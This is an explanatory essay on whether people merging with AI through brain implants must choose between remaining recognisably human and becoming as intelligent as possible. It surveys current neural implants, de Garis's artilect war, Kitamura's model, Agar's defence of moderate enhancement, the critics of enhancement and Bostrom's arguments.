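# Staying human or becoming as intelligent as possible: the choice facing human-AI cyborgs

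## What the choice is and how it came to be posed

A cyborg is a person for whom a machine, closely coupled to the brain, does part of the thinking. Nobody quite fits that description yet, but several companies are building devices that could lead there, and engineers, philosophers and futurists have argued for decades about what would happen to people who merged extensively with machines. A recurring worry in their writing is that past some point a person might have to choose between staying recognisably human and becoming as intelligent as possible, because the machinery that adds intelligence would alter or overwhelm the human parts of the mind.

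Suppose a clinic offers a structural engineer a series of implants, and she can stop after any of them. The first does her arithmetic and recalls any document she has read. The second drafts her designs before she has consciously begun on them. Later ones weigh her options in a negotiation, work out what her friends probably feel, and advise her on which ambitions to keep. Each implant does about as much thinking as her brain and all the earlier implants combined, so her brain supplies about half of the total after the first, a quarter after the second and a thousandth after the tenth. Her brain remains intact, but around the sixth or seventh implant she might wonder whether the decisions she acts on are hers, and whether she should have asked this sooner.

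The implants raise the engineer's cognitive capacity, which is how well and how fast she can learn, reason, remember and solve problems. She fears for both her own character and human nature, meaning the evolved motives, emotions and abilities that humans widely share. Augmentation is the use of technology to raise a person's mental abilities. It becomes radical enhancement when it raises an ability far beyond what any human can now reach. A posthuman is a being descended from or made out of a human, with at least one central capacity far outside the human range. The engineer will become one if she keeps accepting implants.

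Implants are only one route. The mildest is to consult AI outside the head. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, distinguish such tools from enhancements proper, since a calculator does the multiplication for someone without improving their mathematical ability. (Their term "intellectual augmentation" covers both, so it is broader than augmentation as defined above.) A brain-computer interface, or BCI, connects the brain directly to a computer, through either surgically implanted electrodes or sensors outside the skull, which are safer but give a coarser reading. Most BCIs only record; two-way versions, which also stimulate the brain, were still in research and development when Erler and Müller wrote. Drugs and gene editing act on the biological brain and need no machine. The most extreme route is the upload, a working copy of a particular person's mind running on a computer, which nobody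 has yet made.

The choice becomes serious when a machine takes over thinking that the person's own brain used to do. It hardly arises for someone who asks a chatbot for advice and then makes up their own mind.

### What implants do in 2026

Present devices are far less capable than the engineer's. The N1 implant from Neuralink, a company Elon Musk founded in 2016, records neural activity through 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, and software turns the signals into commands for a computer. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to launch its first pivotal trial, a late-stage study whose results could support an application to sell the device. Silverman reported in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in the company's work, and that the implant remains investigational and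 does not restore movement, sensation or natural speech. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists active trials for controlling computers and robotic arms and for decoding words from people with severe speech impairments, and an upcoming trial for vision.

The benchmark for an implant's speed is an able-bodied person using an ordinary mouse, who reaches 8 to 10 bits per second according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). (A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.) Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain, though Aleph is developing a rival method and has an interest in the comparison. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance calls Noland Arbaugh, who in January 2024 became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, "the closest thing we have to a cyborg." Arbaugh does seem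 to be the closest, but the device reads out where he wants a cursor to go and does none of his reasoning for him.

The companies' stated aims go much further. On the Austin Chamber's *Neuralink* page, the company promises to restore autonomy to people with unmet medical needs and to "unlock new dimensions of human potential". One reason Musk has given is that even benign AI would leave people behind, but with a brain-machine interface "we can actually go along for the ..." (quoted in Fortune, 2022). Fortune replied that a two-way link could just as easily let machines control people.

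The newer company Merge Labs wants to "bridge biological and artificial intelligence" and plans to connect with neurons through molecules instead of electrodes. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it in a personal capacity, and OpenAI announced its own investment in *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026). Merge Labs raised $252 million, which Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) attributed to an expectation in Silicon Valley that AI will become so advanced that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. Merge Labs says it aims to maximise "human ability, agency, and experience", as if more of one never meant less of another, but people who think a choice is coming deny this.

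### The argument for a forced choice

Writers on the subject seldom set their argument out step by step. The following is a reconstruction.

1. A very large gain in cognitive capacity requires changing the human parts of a mind, or else adding so much machinery that the human parts count for very little.
2. The human parts matter. A person loses something of real worth if they go, or if they stop counting.
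3. The gain in capacity matters too, for what the person could then understand, make and experience.
4. So anyone who could have the gain must choose how much of the one to give up for the other.

The second and third premises both have able defenders. The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues for keeping human limits, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a posthuman life could be better than any human one. Most of the difficulty is in the first premise, which conflates two different claims. One claim is that someone who wanted performance above all might change their brain, because a brain that gets bored, takes offence and falls in love may work poorly with fast machinery. The other is that the brain stays the same but becomes a smaller share of the whole.

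It is not obvious that the human parts of a cyborg's mind are lost when they shrink to a tiny share of its processing. A mother's love for her children does not weaken merely because a lot of arithmetic is going on alongside it. To conclude that the human parts are lost, one must also assume that they matter only while they steer the rest or make up a fair portion of the person's mental life, and that they can do neither once their share is tiny. These assumptions may well be true, but they need their own defence, which a calculation of shares does not provide.

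"Must choose" is also ambiguous between a true trade-off, in which more of one thing always means less of the other, and a path that is merely risky. Suppose, crudely, that one could measure how much of human nature a mind keeps, and let h(c) be the most that any mind of capacity c can keep. In a true trade-off, h falls whenever c rises, however skilled the surgeons are. If the path is merely risky, h stays level. A mind can then have great capacity and keep its human nature intact, but people may botch the attempt to reach that state. Similarly, repairing a heart valve can kill the patient, even though having a sound heart is compatible with being alive.

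The engineer should act differently in the two cases. If the path is only risky, she has reason to go slowly, test each implant, insist on being able to reverse it, and wait for better ones, and she may end up with everything she wanted. If there is a true trade-off, caution still protects her from accidents, but she can't avoid losing some of her humanity as she becomes more intelligent, so she has to decide which she prefers. Mixed cases are also possible. Learning to read enlarges what people can think about and does not seem to make anyone less human, so if there is a trade-off, it presumably begins above the level that literate people have reached. Also, h combines many traits into one number. Someone might keep their sense of humour and lose their fear of death, and it is unclear whether that person has kept more or less than someone who did the opposite.

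Four disputes lie behind the disagreement over whether to accept the implants:

- Whether the person survives. Philosophers distinguish numerical identity, which is being one and the same individual over time, from narrative identity, a person's own sense of who they are, with its life story, character and commitments. The engineer could conceivably keep the first and lose the second.
- Whether her terminal values survive, meaning whatever she cares about for its own sake. The fear is of value drift, a gradual change in those values that her earlier self might reject.
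- Whether she can choose rationally at all, given that she cannot know beforehand what the later life would be like.
- Whether competition from other augmented people, or from AI, would leave her free to refuse.

A detailed model of human values could conceivably help with some of these. It would describe what people care about, why, and how that changes, and AI would probably have to build it.

### From the astronaut to the artilect

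Manfred Clynes, a scientist and inventor, and Nathan Kline, a psychiatrist, introduced the word "cyborg" in their 1960 article *Cyborgs and Space*. They proposed fitting astronauts with devices and drugs that would automatically regulate the body in places where an unaided human would die, so that the astronauts could explore and think without having to attend to staying alive. Because Clynes and Kline wanted to adapt the body and leave the mind free, they had no reason to treat being human and being intelligent as competing goals.

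Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who worked on what he called artificial brains, did set them against each other, though he only later found a place for cyborgs. *The 21st. Century Artilect* (de Garis, 1990), an essay written in 1989, predicted a bitter conflict over "artilects", his word for artificial intellects far superior to human ones. The Cosmists would want to let such machines evolve as they wished. The "Terras", later called Terrans, would oppose them for the sake of human survival and dominance on Earth. The essay had no camp for people who wanted to become artilects. *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001), a book manuscript, also opens with two groups.

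*The Artilect War*, a 2008 paper by de Garis, describes the Cyborgs as a camp of people who want to become artilects by adding components to their brains, bit by bit. They would rather experience growing intelligence than watch machines do so. Some also hope to end the quarrel, since if everyone became an artilect there would be no humans left for artilects to threaten. De Garis instead expects that the sight of more and more cyborgs in daily life would alarm the Terrans and bring forward a first strike, in a war that he thinks would kill billions. When he asked audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk, the split was usually between 40/60 and 60/40. These were informal yes-or-no votes among people who had just heard him speak, with no separate option for would-be cyborgs.

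The Terrans' hostility to cyborgs rests on a calculation. De Garis credits the brain with 10^11 neurons (a one followed by eleven zeros), each connecting to about 10^4 others, and each connection signalling at no more than about 10 bits per second:

10^11 × 10^4 × 10 = 10^16 bits per second.

Beside it he sets a hand-held machine that stores one bit on each of its 10^24 atoms and can switch each atom in a femtosecond, or 10^15 times a second. Multiplying gives 10^39, and he rounds to "roughly" 10^40. Couple the two, and the brain's share of the processing is

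10^16 ÷ 10^40 = 10^-24,

or one part in a trillion trillion. The structural engineer, halving her brain's share with every implant, would get there at about the eightieth. With an artilect the size of an asteroid, which de Garis puts at 10^52 bits per second, the share drops to one part in 10^36.

On these numbers, the Terran attitude is easy to understand. Removing the brain from such a hybrid would not measurably change its processing rate, so the hybrid is an artilect even with its brain. Terrans therefore count the Cyborgs with the Cosmists. De Garis adds a more visceral motive, the horror of parents at seeing their children turn into something utterly alien to them.

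De Garis's hardware forecast failed. He extrapolated Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to reach one bit per atom by about 2020, which would put some 125 billion terabytes in an object the size of an apple. Nothing like that exists in 2026. The missed date does limited damage to the Terran argument, however, because a machine a trillion times slower than the one he imagined would still be about a trillion times faster than the brain.

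The more serious objection is that raw bit rates do not measure intelligence. De Garis partly concedes this in 2008, when he remarks that the best supercomputers were already close to his figure for the brain and yet "far from being intelligent by human standards". Colleagues had raised the objection earlier, and in the 2001 manuscript he replies that human beings prove that matter can be arranged into something intelligent, so science will sooner or later learn how to do the same. This reply has some force against someone who thinks intelligent machines are impossible, but it gives no reason to think that 10^24 times the bit rate brings 10^24 times the intelligence, or anything close. Nor does it show that a brain supplying 10^-24 of the processing supplies only that fraction of what matters. Someone who picks a film for the evening contributes a few bits while the television processes billions,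 but that person still chose the film. It is harder to say whether a slow brain could keep making the important choices inside a much faster hybrid, and the answer depends partly on what the hybrid's rivals are doing.

### A recent model of the trade-off

De Garis's numbers imply a trade-off between capacity and humanity. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) includes such a trade-off in a formal model. Kitamura compares adding brain organoids, which are pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, to a living brain with adding a brain-machine interface or a hybrid of the two. No one can yet do any of this at the scale he imagines, and he calls integrating organoids and interfaces into the human brain a challenge for future research.

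He scores each method on processing capacity, identity risk and whether the user's consent is authentic. Given good enough engineering, the processing capacity of every method can grow without limit. Identity risk means danger to the user's sense of self and continuity of consciousness, and he assumes that it is zero with no organoid and rises with the organoid's size. For consent, he assumes that any processing that directly settles whether it is valid must take place in the user's own brain. An interface can give that brain only as much information as it can handle, so with an interface alone the capacity for authentic consent soon reaches a limit, no matter how powerful the outside machine is, while adding living tissue raises that limit.

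Kitamura argues algebraically that the hybrid is the best option. If a user needs a certain total gain in capacity, organoids alone would have to supply all of it with living tissue. In the hybrid, the machine supplies some of the gain, so the organoid can be smaller, which Kitamura assumes means a smaller risk to identity. He then supposes that AI ability grows exponentially and that people adopt only as much augmentation as they need to keep up. At first they need none, and later any of the methods is enough. Eventually the interface reaches its limit, and only organoids or hybrids let people keep up.

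Kitamura calls the hybrid's identity risk "controlled". The risk is lower than with organoids alone, but by his own equations it does not stay constant. The ceiling on consent rises only when the living part grows, so a user who wants to match an exponentially improving AI and still give real consent has to keep adding tissue. Adding tissue raises the risk, so the hybrid slows the loss of identity but does not stop it.

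Kitamura's assumptions are more doubtful than the algebra. Kitamura takes the premise that risk grows with organoid size from earlier discussions, without offering measurements. The organoid is also treated as enough a part of the user to consent on their behalf but foreign enough to endanger their identity, and these two roles are hard to reconcile. The interface scores zero on identity risk only because organoid size is the risk function's sole input. A Terran would object that this is backwards, because de Garis's hybrid adds no living tissue and the machine reduces the human being to one part in a trillion trillion.

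## The case for staying recognisably human

Nicholas Agar makes the fullest case for keeping human limits. In *Humanity's End* (2010) and *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), he rejects radical enhancement but endorses moderate enhancement, which lifts abilities to levels "within or close to what is currently possible for human beings". *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford, 2021) lists Agar's markers for the human limit: Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's sprinting and the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived from 1875 to 1997.

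Agar mostly asks the prudential question of whether an enhancement is good for the person who gets it, which is separate from whether it is morally permissible or good for society. His work is therefore useful to the structural engineer with her series of implants, who wants to know where to stop for her own sake.

### Two ways of valuing an enhancement

The philosopher John Danaher's *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) sets out the contrast at the centre of Agar's second book. Under the objective ideal, the more an enhancement raises an ability, the better it is for the person. The benefits may diminish, so that the first 400 extra years of life count for more than the next 400, but extra ability never makes a life worse. Agar attributes this view to the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Max More. Under the anthropocentric ideal, one values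 an enhancement by human standards, so a bigger enhancement can be worth less than a smaller one. For example, an extra 100 IQ points might improve someone's life, while an extra 500 might make it worse.

Agar doesn't think that either ideal is false. They track different kinds of value, and he explains the difference with an idea from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Chess can bring a player external goods, such as prize money, which she could also have got in some other way. It also has internal goods, such as working out a plan across the board, which she can only get by playing. An ability has instrumental value so far as it brings external goods, and intrinsic value so far as using it gives the person internal ones. Agar judges an enhancement by the balance of the two, as McBain (2014), in *Review of "Truly Human Enhancement"*, explains. In rough symbols, the value to a person of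 having capacity c is

V(c) = E(c) + I(c),

where E stands for the external goods and I for the internal ones. E keeps rising with c. Agar's claim is that for many human activities I rises at first, peaks somewhere near the top of the human range, and then falls. Someone who looks only at E will conclude that more is always better.

### A chess player with a small improvement and a huge one

A club chess player may be just good enough to follow a grandmaster's published notes. If a moderate enhancement improves her memory and concentration until she plays at grandmaster strength, she wins some money. She also gets more of what she plays for, because she now sees combinations she used to miss.

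Then a surgeon gives her a chip with the powers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. According to the review of *Truly Human Enhancement* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Deep Blue held 700,000 games in memory and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. The following numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Agar expects.

| | External goods | Internal goods | Total |
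|---|---|---|---|
| Club player | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Grandmaster strength | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| With the chip | 10 | 1 | 11 |

The chip makes her a far stronger player but leaves her worse off than the moderate enhancement did. She is still better off than when she started, since on these figures her winnings more than make up for the lost enjoyment. So a fall in internal goods is not enough to condemn radical enhancement. Agar also needs either a steep fall or a reason to discount the external goods. In chess there is such a reason, because once her rivals have chips too, her winnings drop back to about 2 and her total to 3.

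The internal goods fall if the chip finds the move and she merely plays it, because she then gets about as much out of the game as someone copying moves from a phone. This will often be true of a cyborg, whose machine by definition does part of the thinking. But if she consciously surveys 200 million positions a second, she is certainly playing, and she may love it.

Agar relies on an argument about imagination for cases of this second sort. Chess fans enjoy Kasparov's games because they can roughly simulate his thinking, and he presumably once played about as they do. They can't simulate Deep Blue's processing in this way. Agar calls this ability veridical engagement, which Danaher's *Veridical Engagement and Radical Enhancement* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014) defines as being able to imagine more or less accurately what it is like to do something. When Haile Gebrselassie won the 2008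 Berlin marathon in 2 hours, 3 minutes and 59 seconds, people could relate to the feat and argued about whether anyone would break two hours. Agar expects them to care less about runners whose blood carries respirocytes. These hypothetical microscopic robots would let a person sprint for a quarter of an hour or more, so a race might have to be 262 miles long to challenge such runners.

Danaher objects that this argument seems to explain the psychology of what excites spectators, when Agar needed to show what people have reason to value. He also finds the super-marathon easy to imagine, since he can imagine both sprinting and running for a long time. Even the chess example looks weaker than it did in 2014. Grandmasters have pored over the games of AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that taught itself chess, and Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan wrote a book about them, *Game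 Changer* (2019). But these readers mostly took away ideas that a human player can grasp and use, so Agar is not entirely wrong about what interests people.

Agar concedes that posthumans might find their new activities thrilling, much as adults enjoy things that mean nothing to a child. His argument from imagination therefore shows at most that people today can't appreciate those activities. That is a reason for caution, but not a reason to think the activities would have little value.

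### Leaving the cure for cancer to machines

Medical discoveries are harder to discount than chess winnings. If a radically enhanced scientist could cure cancer, it would be perverse to let patients die so that researchers could keep enjoying their work at a human level. Danaher (2014), in *Should we bet on radical enhancement?*, reports Agar's reply that this is a false choice, because people can build machines to find the cure and leave the scientist's brain roughly as it is.

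Agar argues that a pharaoh who wants a pyramid built faster should invest in machines that cut and haul stone rather than in drugs and robotic limbs for his workers, because the machines' designers do not have to fit them to human biology. Brain implants have the same disadvantage as the limbs, since engineers must get electrodes to work with living neurons, whereas an outside computer needs only a decent screen. Danaher lays the decision out as a tree with four outcomes: radical or moderate enhancement, each with or without the cure. The scientist would lose her present internal goods in both radical branches, so moderate enhancement is the better choice if outside machines are at least as likely as radical enhancement to deliver the cure.

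Danaher notices that the tree leaves out any new internal goods that radical enhancement might bring. This omission matters more than he allows. A computer can produce a cure or a proof for someone, but it can't understand it for her, and people who want more intelligence say that understanding is one of their main reasons. Agar's reply deals well with external goods but doesn't address this desire for understanding.

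Another objection draws on Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind thesis, which holds that notebooks and calculators can literally be parts of a person's mind. If so, everyone is already a cyborg, and the line between an implant and a laptop looks arbitrary. Agar accepts that the thesis may be useful in psychology but answers that some ways of being a cyborg may be more valuable than others. That seems right, and it also suggests that the skull is not the important boundary, since a scientist who lets a chatbot do all her thinking loses the internal goods of science even if she has no implant.

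### Particular people and particular novels

The argument from imagination lacked a principle about what people ought to value, and the political philosopher G. A. Cohen offers one that would work. He defends a "conservative bias" in favour of valuable things that already exist. Suppose an artist could make a finer statue by destroying a fine one. Cohen thinks there is a reason to leave the first statue alone even though replacing it would add beauty to the world, but a big enough gain could outweigh that reason.

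Davies (2017), in *Enhancement and the Conservative Bias*, supports Agar by applying this principle to relationships, where most people already accept something like it. Anyone who would drop a friend for a new one with more of the same good qualities is not a good friend. The biblical Job loses his ten children and later has ten more, but few parents would think the new children made up for the loss. Agar and McDonald (2017), in *Human Enhancement and the Story of Job*, argue that the danger to relationships gives almost all humans a compelling reason to refuse too much enhancement.

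Agar describes two ways a marriage could fail. If only one partner enhances radically, the pastimes they share become too simple for that partner, and the two end up like an adult and a child. If both do, their new interests may pull them in different directions. Davies finds the second prediction poorly supported, because a couple who love music will probably still love music, even if they leave Bach behind for something more complex. He also doubts that the first couple would have nothing left to share, since very clever people still enjoy food, sex, sport and travel. He grants that the gap between them would be wider than any couple has had to bridge so far. He concludes that the risk to relationships gives many people a real reason against radical cognitive enhancement, though large benefits could outweigh it. Radical enhancement has large effects by definition, so its benefits might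 often be large enough.

The same kind of argument applies to other attachments. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, gives the example of a lifelong passion for Jane Austen, whose novels matter to readers because of what they reveal about human beings. He sees "nothing objectively inferior about being posthuman" or about being a chimpanzee, but he thinks becoming either would be a mistake for him, given what he cares about.

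In *Humanity's End* Agar calls this position species relativism: members of one species may properly value experiences that have no value for members of another. His favourite illustration is the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens replace people with emotionless "pod people" who are perfectly content and want everyone else to join them. Their contentment gives a human no reason to become one. Davies thinks species is irrelevant. A young radical may dread becoming a ruthless capitalist like her father, and have good reason to resist it, even though ruthless capitalists are as human as anyone. On this version, the argument depends on how deeply someone holds a value, not on how typical of humans it is. This seems to me more defensible to readers who share Agar's attachments, but it means the argument no longer applies to everyone. Someone who cares little for her friends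 or for Austen, and longs to understand physics, has no such reason to refuse.

Danaher asked why a person could not change gradually, keeping strong links between each stage and the next. Agar answered that dementia is often gradual too, and people rightly try to prevent it. The comparison shows that a bad outcome is still bad when it comes about slowly, but it doesn't show that the outcome of this change would be bad, which was the point in dispute.

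Agar also worries that enhancement would have no natural stopping point. Children outgrow one set of interests after another until they reach a fairly settled adulthood, but someone who kept enhancing herself would never stop outgrowing hers. Davies compares this to walking along an endless beach that gets slightly better the further one goes. A group that always moves on to the next stretch never sits down, but most people can decide that a spot is good enough, even if their choice is a little arbitrary. He concludes that a person might reasonably stop before any radical enhancement or partway into it.

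It is also unclear where "moderate" enhancement ends, as McBain complains. A more serious problem is that Agar defines moderate enhancement by what is currently possible for human beings, so each round could raise the limit for the next. Blackford, who hopes for a radically enhanced civilisation eventually, recommends almost exactly this route, with pauses to take stock. To rule it out, Agar would have to fix the standard at the abilities of people today.

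### The "Cyborg Slide"

Sarah Pessin (2026), a philosopher at the University of Denver, makes a related case about ordinary social life. In a January 2026 essay, she calls the coming decade the "Cyborg Slide", when people gain new abilities and shed parts of their humanity. Her cyborgs include people who live through their devices, a much broader group than people with machines coupled to their brains.

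Pessin argues that much of what people value depends on "slow and small" conditions. Friendship as people have known it assumes a limited number of acquaintances and years. An inside joke has to leave most people out, so no one can share one with millions of strangers. Forgiveness requires people to have known each other slowly enough to hurt and be hurt. She thinks that if people outgrow these limits, they will lose these experiences entirely, not just enjoy them less.

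Pessin is surely right about inside jokes, more or less by definition. But her examples count against having too many relationships, and greater intelligence doesn't force anyone to have more of them. Two friends with equally fast minds could keep a small circle, and an afternoon might hold as much shared history for them as a year does now. Problems would arise between a fast mind and a slow one, or if fast minds grew impatient with company altogether. She wants people to weigh how each piece of the technology would improve their lives and which cherished experiences it might take away, but she doesn't ask them to refuse it.

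### Equality, authorship and gifts

Several better-known defenders of human nature argue from morality or politics rather than the individual's own good, and some of their arguments do not apply to an adult who chooses for herself.

In *The Future of Human Nature* (2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to parents choosing their children's genes. A teenager can argue with her upbringing and reject it, but she can't argue with a genetic design. If she knows that someone else wrote it with a purpose in mind, she may no longer see herself as the sole author of her life. The relation between designer and designed is also one-sided in a way that threatens their standing as equals. These objections don't apply to an engineer who picks her own implants, since she is the designer. They would apply if the manufacturer could adjust her ambitions through a software update that she couldn't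 inspect.

Michael Sandel's *The Case Against Perfection* (2007) also mainly criticises ambitious parents, though its argument applies more widely. Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, wants people to see human abilities as gifts that are not wholly our own doing and not wholly ours to use as we like. He argues that the wish to master everything about ourselves destroys this attitude. It spoils parents' unconditional acceptance of a child and adults' humility. It also weakens solidarity, because people who believe they made their own talents will see less reason to share the rewards with the unlucky. Sandel says that one can appreciate giftedness without believing in a giver, but religious writers have welcomed the idea too. *Biotech Enhancement and the History of Redemption*, a theologian's essay in The New Atlantis, uses his reasons for hesitation to give content to Christian claims.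 Sandel's argument is fairly weak when addressed to the engineer. She knows that her implants came from other people's work and that not everyone can afford them, so they might leave her feeling more indebted than her genes did.

Leon Kass's main argument does apply to her. Kass, a physician and philosopher, chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics when it produced *Beyond Therapy* (2003). He argues that when someone improves through study or practice, she can understand how her efforts led to the result, and the achievement is hers. A drug or device works on her while she remains passive, which loosens the tie between her and what she does. The objection is plausible for the chess player whose chip supplies the moves, but it has little force against the earlier, moderate enhancement, after which she still had to study openings and win her own games. Kass seems to be describing what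 Agar calls a loss of internal goods, and this loss grows as the machine takes over more of the activity.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama is concerned about the people who remain unenhanced. In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), he argues that equal rights rest on an essential quality that all human beings share, which he calls Factor X. It is what remains when one sets aside a person's skin colour, class, looks and talents. Factor X combines reason, language, moral choice and emotion in a single whole, so nobody can greatly alter one of them and be sure of keeping the rest. If some people turn themselves into something superior, they may claim superior rights, and the people left behind will no longer share a common nature with them on which to base a protest.

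Agar reaches a similar conclusion without assuming any hidden essence. Most people think a rescuer who can save only one should save a person from a burning building rather than a cat. If radical enhancement produced "post-persons", whose moral status was as far above ours as ours is above a cat's, rescuers ought to save the post-person first. Post-persons might also feel entitled to sacrifice ordinary people for important ends, as people now sacrifice animals in medical research. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews critic replies that beings with better moral judgement might decide that humans have treated animals badly, and treat their own inferiors more kindly than we do. Even if they did, ordinary people would depend on their kindness. Fukuyama's argument and this one give society a reason to restrain the engineer, but they give her a reason to hold back only if she cares what happens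 to the others.

Bernard Williams's "The Human Prejudice" (2006) defends loyalty to human beings against the charge that it resembles racism. Williams accepts that humans have no special importance from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks the universe has no point of view. But he argues that human beings matter to one another, and that "he's a human being" is a reason people can openly give for helping someone. He imagines wiser, well-intentioned aliens who arrive and conclude that they should take charge of humanity. Williams thinks the question left to ask then is "Which side are you on?", and that someone who sided with the aliens because of their superior judgement would have missed something about loyalty.

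Williams's argument does apply to an adult such as the engineer, but it only permits her to stay on the human side and doesn't forbid her to leave it. If a posthuman told her that her marriage and her favourite novels were trivial, she could reject that verdict, and Agar's letter contains nearly the same thought. It is also uncertain who "we" would be in a society where some of her friends had taken all the implants and others none.

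### The bad parts of human nature

Human nature includes cruelty, tribalism and self-deception as well as love and humour. Allen Buchanan, the philosopher who wrote *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), bases an argument on this mixture. As Blackford explains it, people can judge that human nature is partly good and partly bad, so they must have a standard of goodness that is at least partly independent of it. That a trait is part of human nature therefore does not show that it is worth keeping. Buchanan adds that natural selection reliably produces poor designs, because it builds on whatever is already there and hardly acts on what happens to a body after its reproductive years. He sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts "if this can be done without imperiling the good parts".

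Fukuyama argues in a 2004 essay for *Foreign Policy* that our good traits can't be separated from our bad ones. He thinks people who never felt jealous would never feel love, and people with no sense of who belongs to them would not be loyal to anyone. This is a factual claim, probably true of some traits and false of others. It is hard to see what good thing depends on dementia, or on the pleasure some people take in torture. But Buchanan's condition is harder to meet than it looks, since no one yet knows which parts of human motivation depend on which others. A cautious defender of human nature could therefore accept his principle and still object to most actual proposals.

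Buchanan's objection applies less to Agar than to the others, because Agar appeals to what people value and never argues that a trait is good merely because it is human. Blackford disputes that appeal. He says human values vary a great deal and may include a wish to escape human limits. Most people also don't seem to value keeping their values unchanged for its own sake, and it might be human nature to try to alter ourselves.

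The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews is harsher, and compares Agar's horror of the pod people to the horror felt by segregationists in the American South, who also believed a coming change would destroy everything they held dear. Until the first posthumans exist, Agar could reply with a distinction that Bronstein (2010) reports in *Book review*: racism and sexism harm people who exist, whereas a preference against creating posthumans is at worst a prejudice against beings who do not.

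Nick Bostrom's "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) addresses Kass and Fukuyama together. Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as a kind of nobility or excellence, which people can have more or less of. He argues that posthumans could have both without taking any dignity from human beings. Some of what nature gives us is harmful, he says, and people wisely refuse cancer and malaria. Technology and society have already changed humans so much that we might look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer. Modern societies have also extended equal status to groups they once excluded, which suggests that they could do the same for people with very different abilities.

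This seems decisive against the claim that posthumans would lack dignity. But Fukuyama was more worried that ordinary humans would lose theirs in practice, and history is less reassuring on that point than Bostrom suggests. The groups that won equal status could prove that they had the same range of abilities as those who had excluded them. Animals can't prove this, and they still have few rights. None of this affects Agar's prudential argument, because he had already granted that a posthuman life might be excellent for a posthuman.

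### The reversal test

People who defend human limits may simply prefer what they are used to. Psychologists have found this tendency, called status quo bias, in trivial choices. In one experiment, they gave some students a mug and others a bar of chocolate, then offered to swap, and about 90 per cent of each group kept what they had. In "The Reversal Test" (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to detect the same bias in ethics. Applied to intelligence, the test runs as follows.

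1. Someone believes that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would be good. Almost everyone says no.
3. This person now holds that a change in either direction makes things worse, so the present level must be at or near a peak.
4. Intelligence could have settled at many other levels, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had stopped at the best one. The person therefore owes an explanation.
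5. Without a good explanation, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord allow that there may be good reasons to keep a trait as it is. Evolution might have tuned it to circumstances that still hold, or changing it might be costly or dangerous.

According to Bronstein, Agar considers it intellectually lazy to accuse people of status quo bias when they are pointing out possible problems. Agar has better replies to the charge. He favours moderate enhancement, so he isn't defending the present average, and what he has to explain is why the best level of ability would lie near the top of the human range. People in that range invented chess, wrote novels and worked out what to expect of a friend, which explains why these things suit minds like theirs.

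An obvious objection is that posthumans would invent their own games and friendships, which might be better than ours. To answer it, Agar needs Cohen's principle that existing valuable things have a claim to be kept even when better replacements are available. A critic can call this principle status quo bias, but most people would not swap their children for more gifted ones, and would not consider their refusal a bias they should overcome.

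Bostrom and Ord also have a double reversal test, for people who can explain why change in either direction looks bad. Suppose a chemical gets into the water supply and will slowly make everyone less intelligent. Scientists cannot remove it, but they have a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to compensate. Most people would take the therapy. Years later the chemical begins to disappear by itself, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than they were before it arrived. Someone who would not poison the water again to prevent this has accepted the increase they first rejected.

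This argument is powerful for small increases but applies poorly to radical ones, because in the water story the people who make the final decision have much the same values as those who took the therapy. They can therefore be trusted to report whether the change was an improvement. A posthuman would very likely refuse to go back too, but so would a pod person. The New Atlantis' *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature* offers a comparison with a lemur-like ancestor, which could not have imagined a good human life and would be terrified to find itself in one. Humans are glad to have left that ancestor behind, as Agar would predict whether or not it had any reason to want human descendants.

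## The case for becoming more than human

People who want to become posthuman give three reasons, and they often switch between them within a paragraph. Some argue that a posthuman life could be better by standards people already hold. Others argue that nobody would lose anything essential, because humans have always merged with their tools. A few think great intelligence is worth having even if nothing human survives alongside it. Only this last group accepts that the engineer with her series of implants may have to give up her humanity. If either of the first two arguments is completely right, she can have the intelligence and keep most of what she feared losing.

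### Better by standards people already hold

Bostrom's *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008) makes the most careful case that becoming posthuman could give people better lives. Bostrom defines a posthuman capacity as a "general central capacity" that greatly exceeds what any living person could reach without new technology. He lists three general central capacities: healthspan, which is how long someone stays healthy, active and productive; cognition, which includes memory, reasoning, attention and the ability to appreciate things like music and humour; and emotion, which is the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people. A person needs only one posthuman capacity to be posthuman, so a woman as vigorous at 170 as she had been at 30 would qualify even if her intelligence were ordinary.

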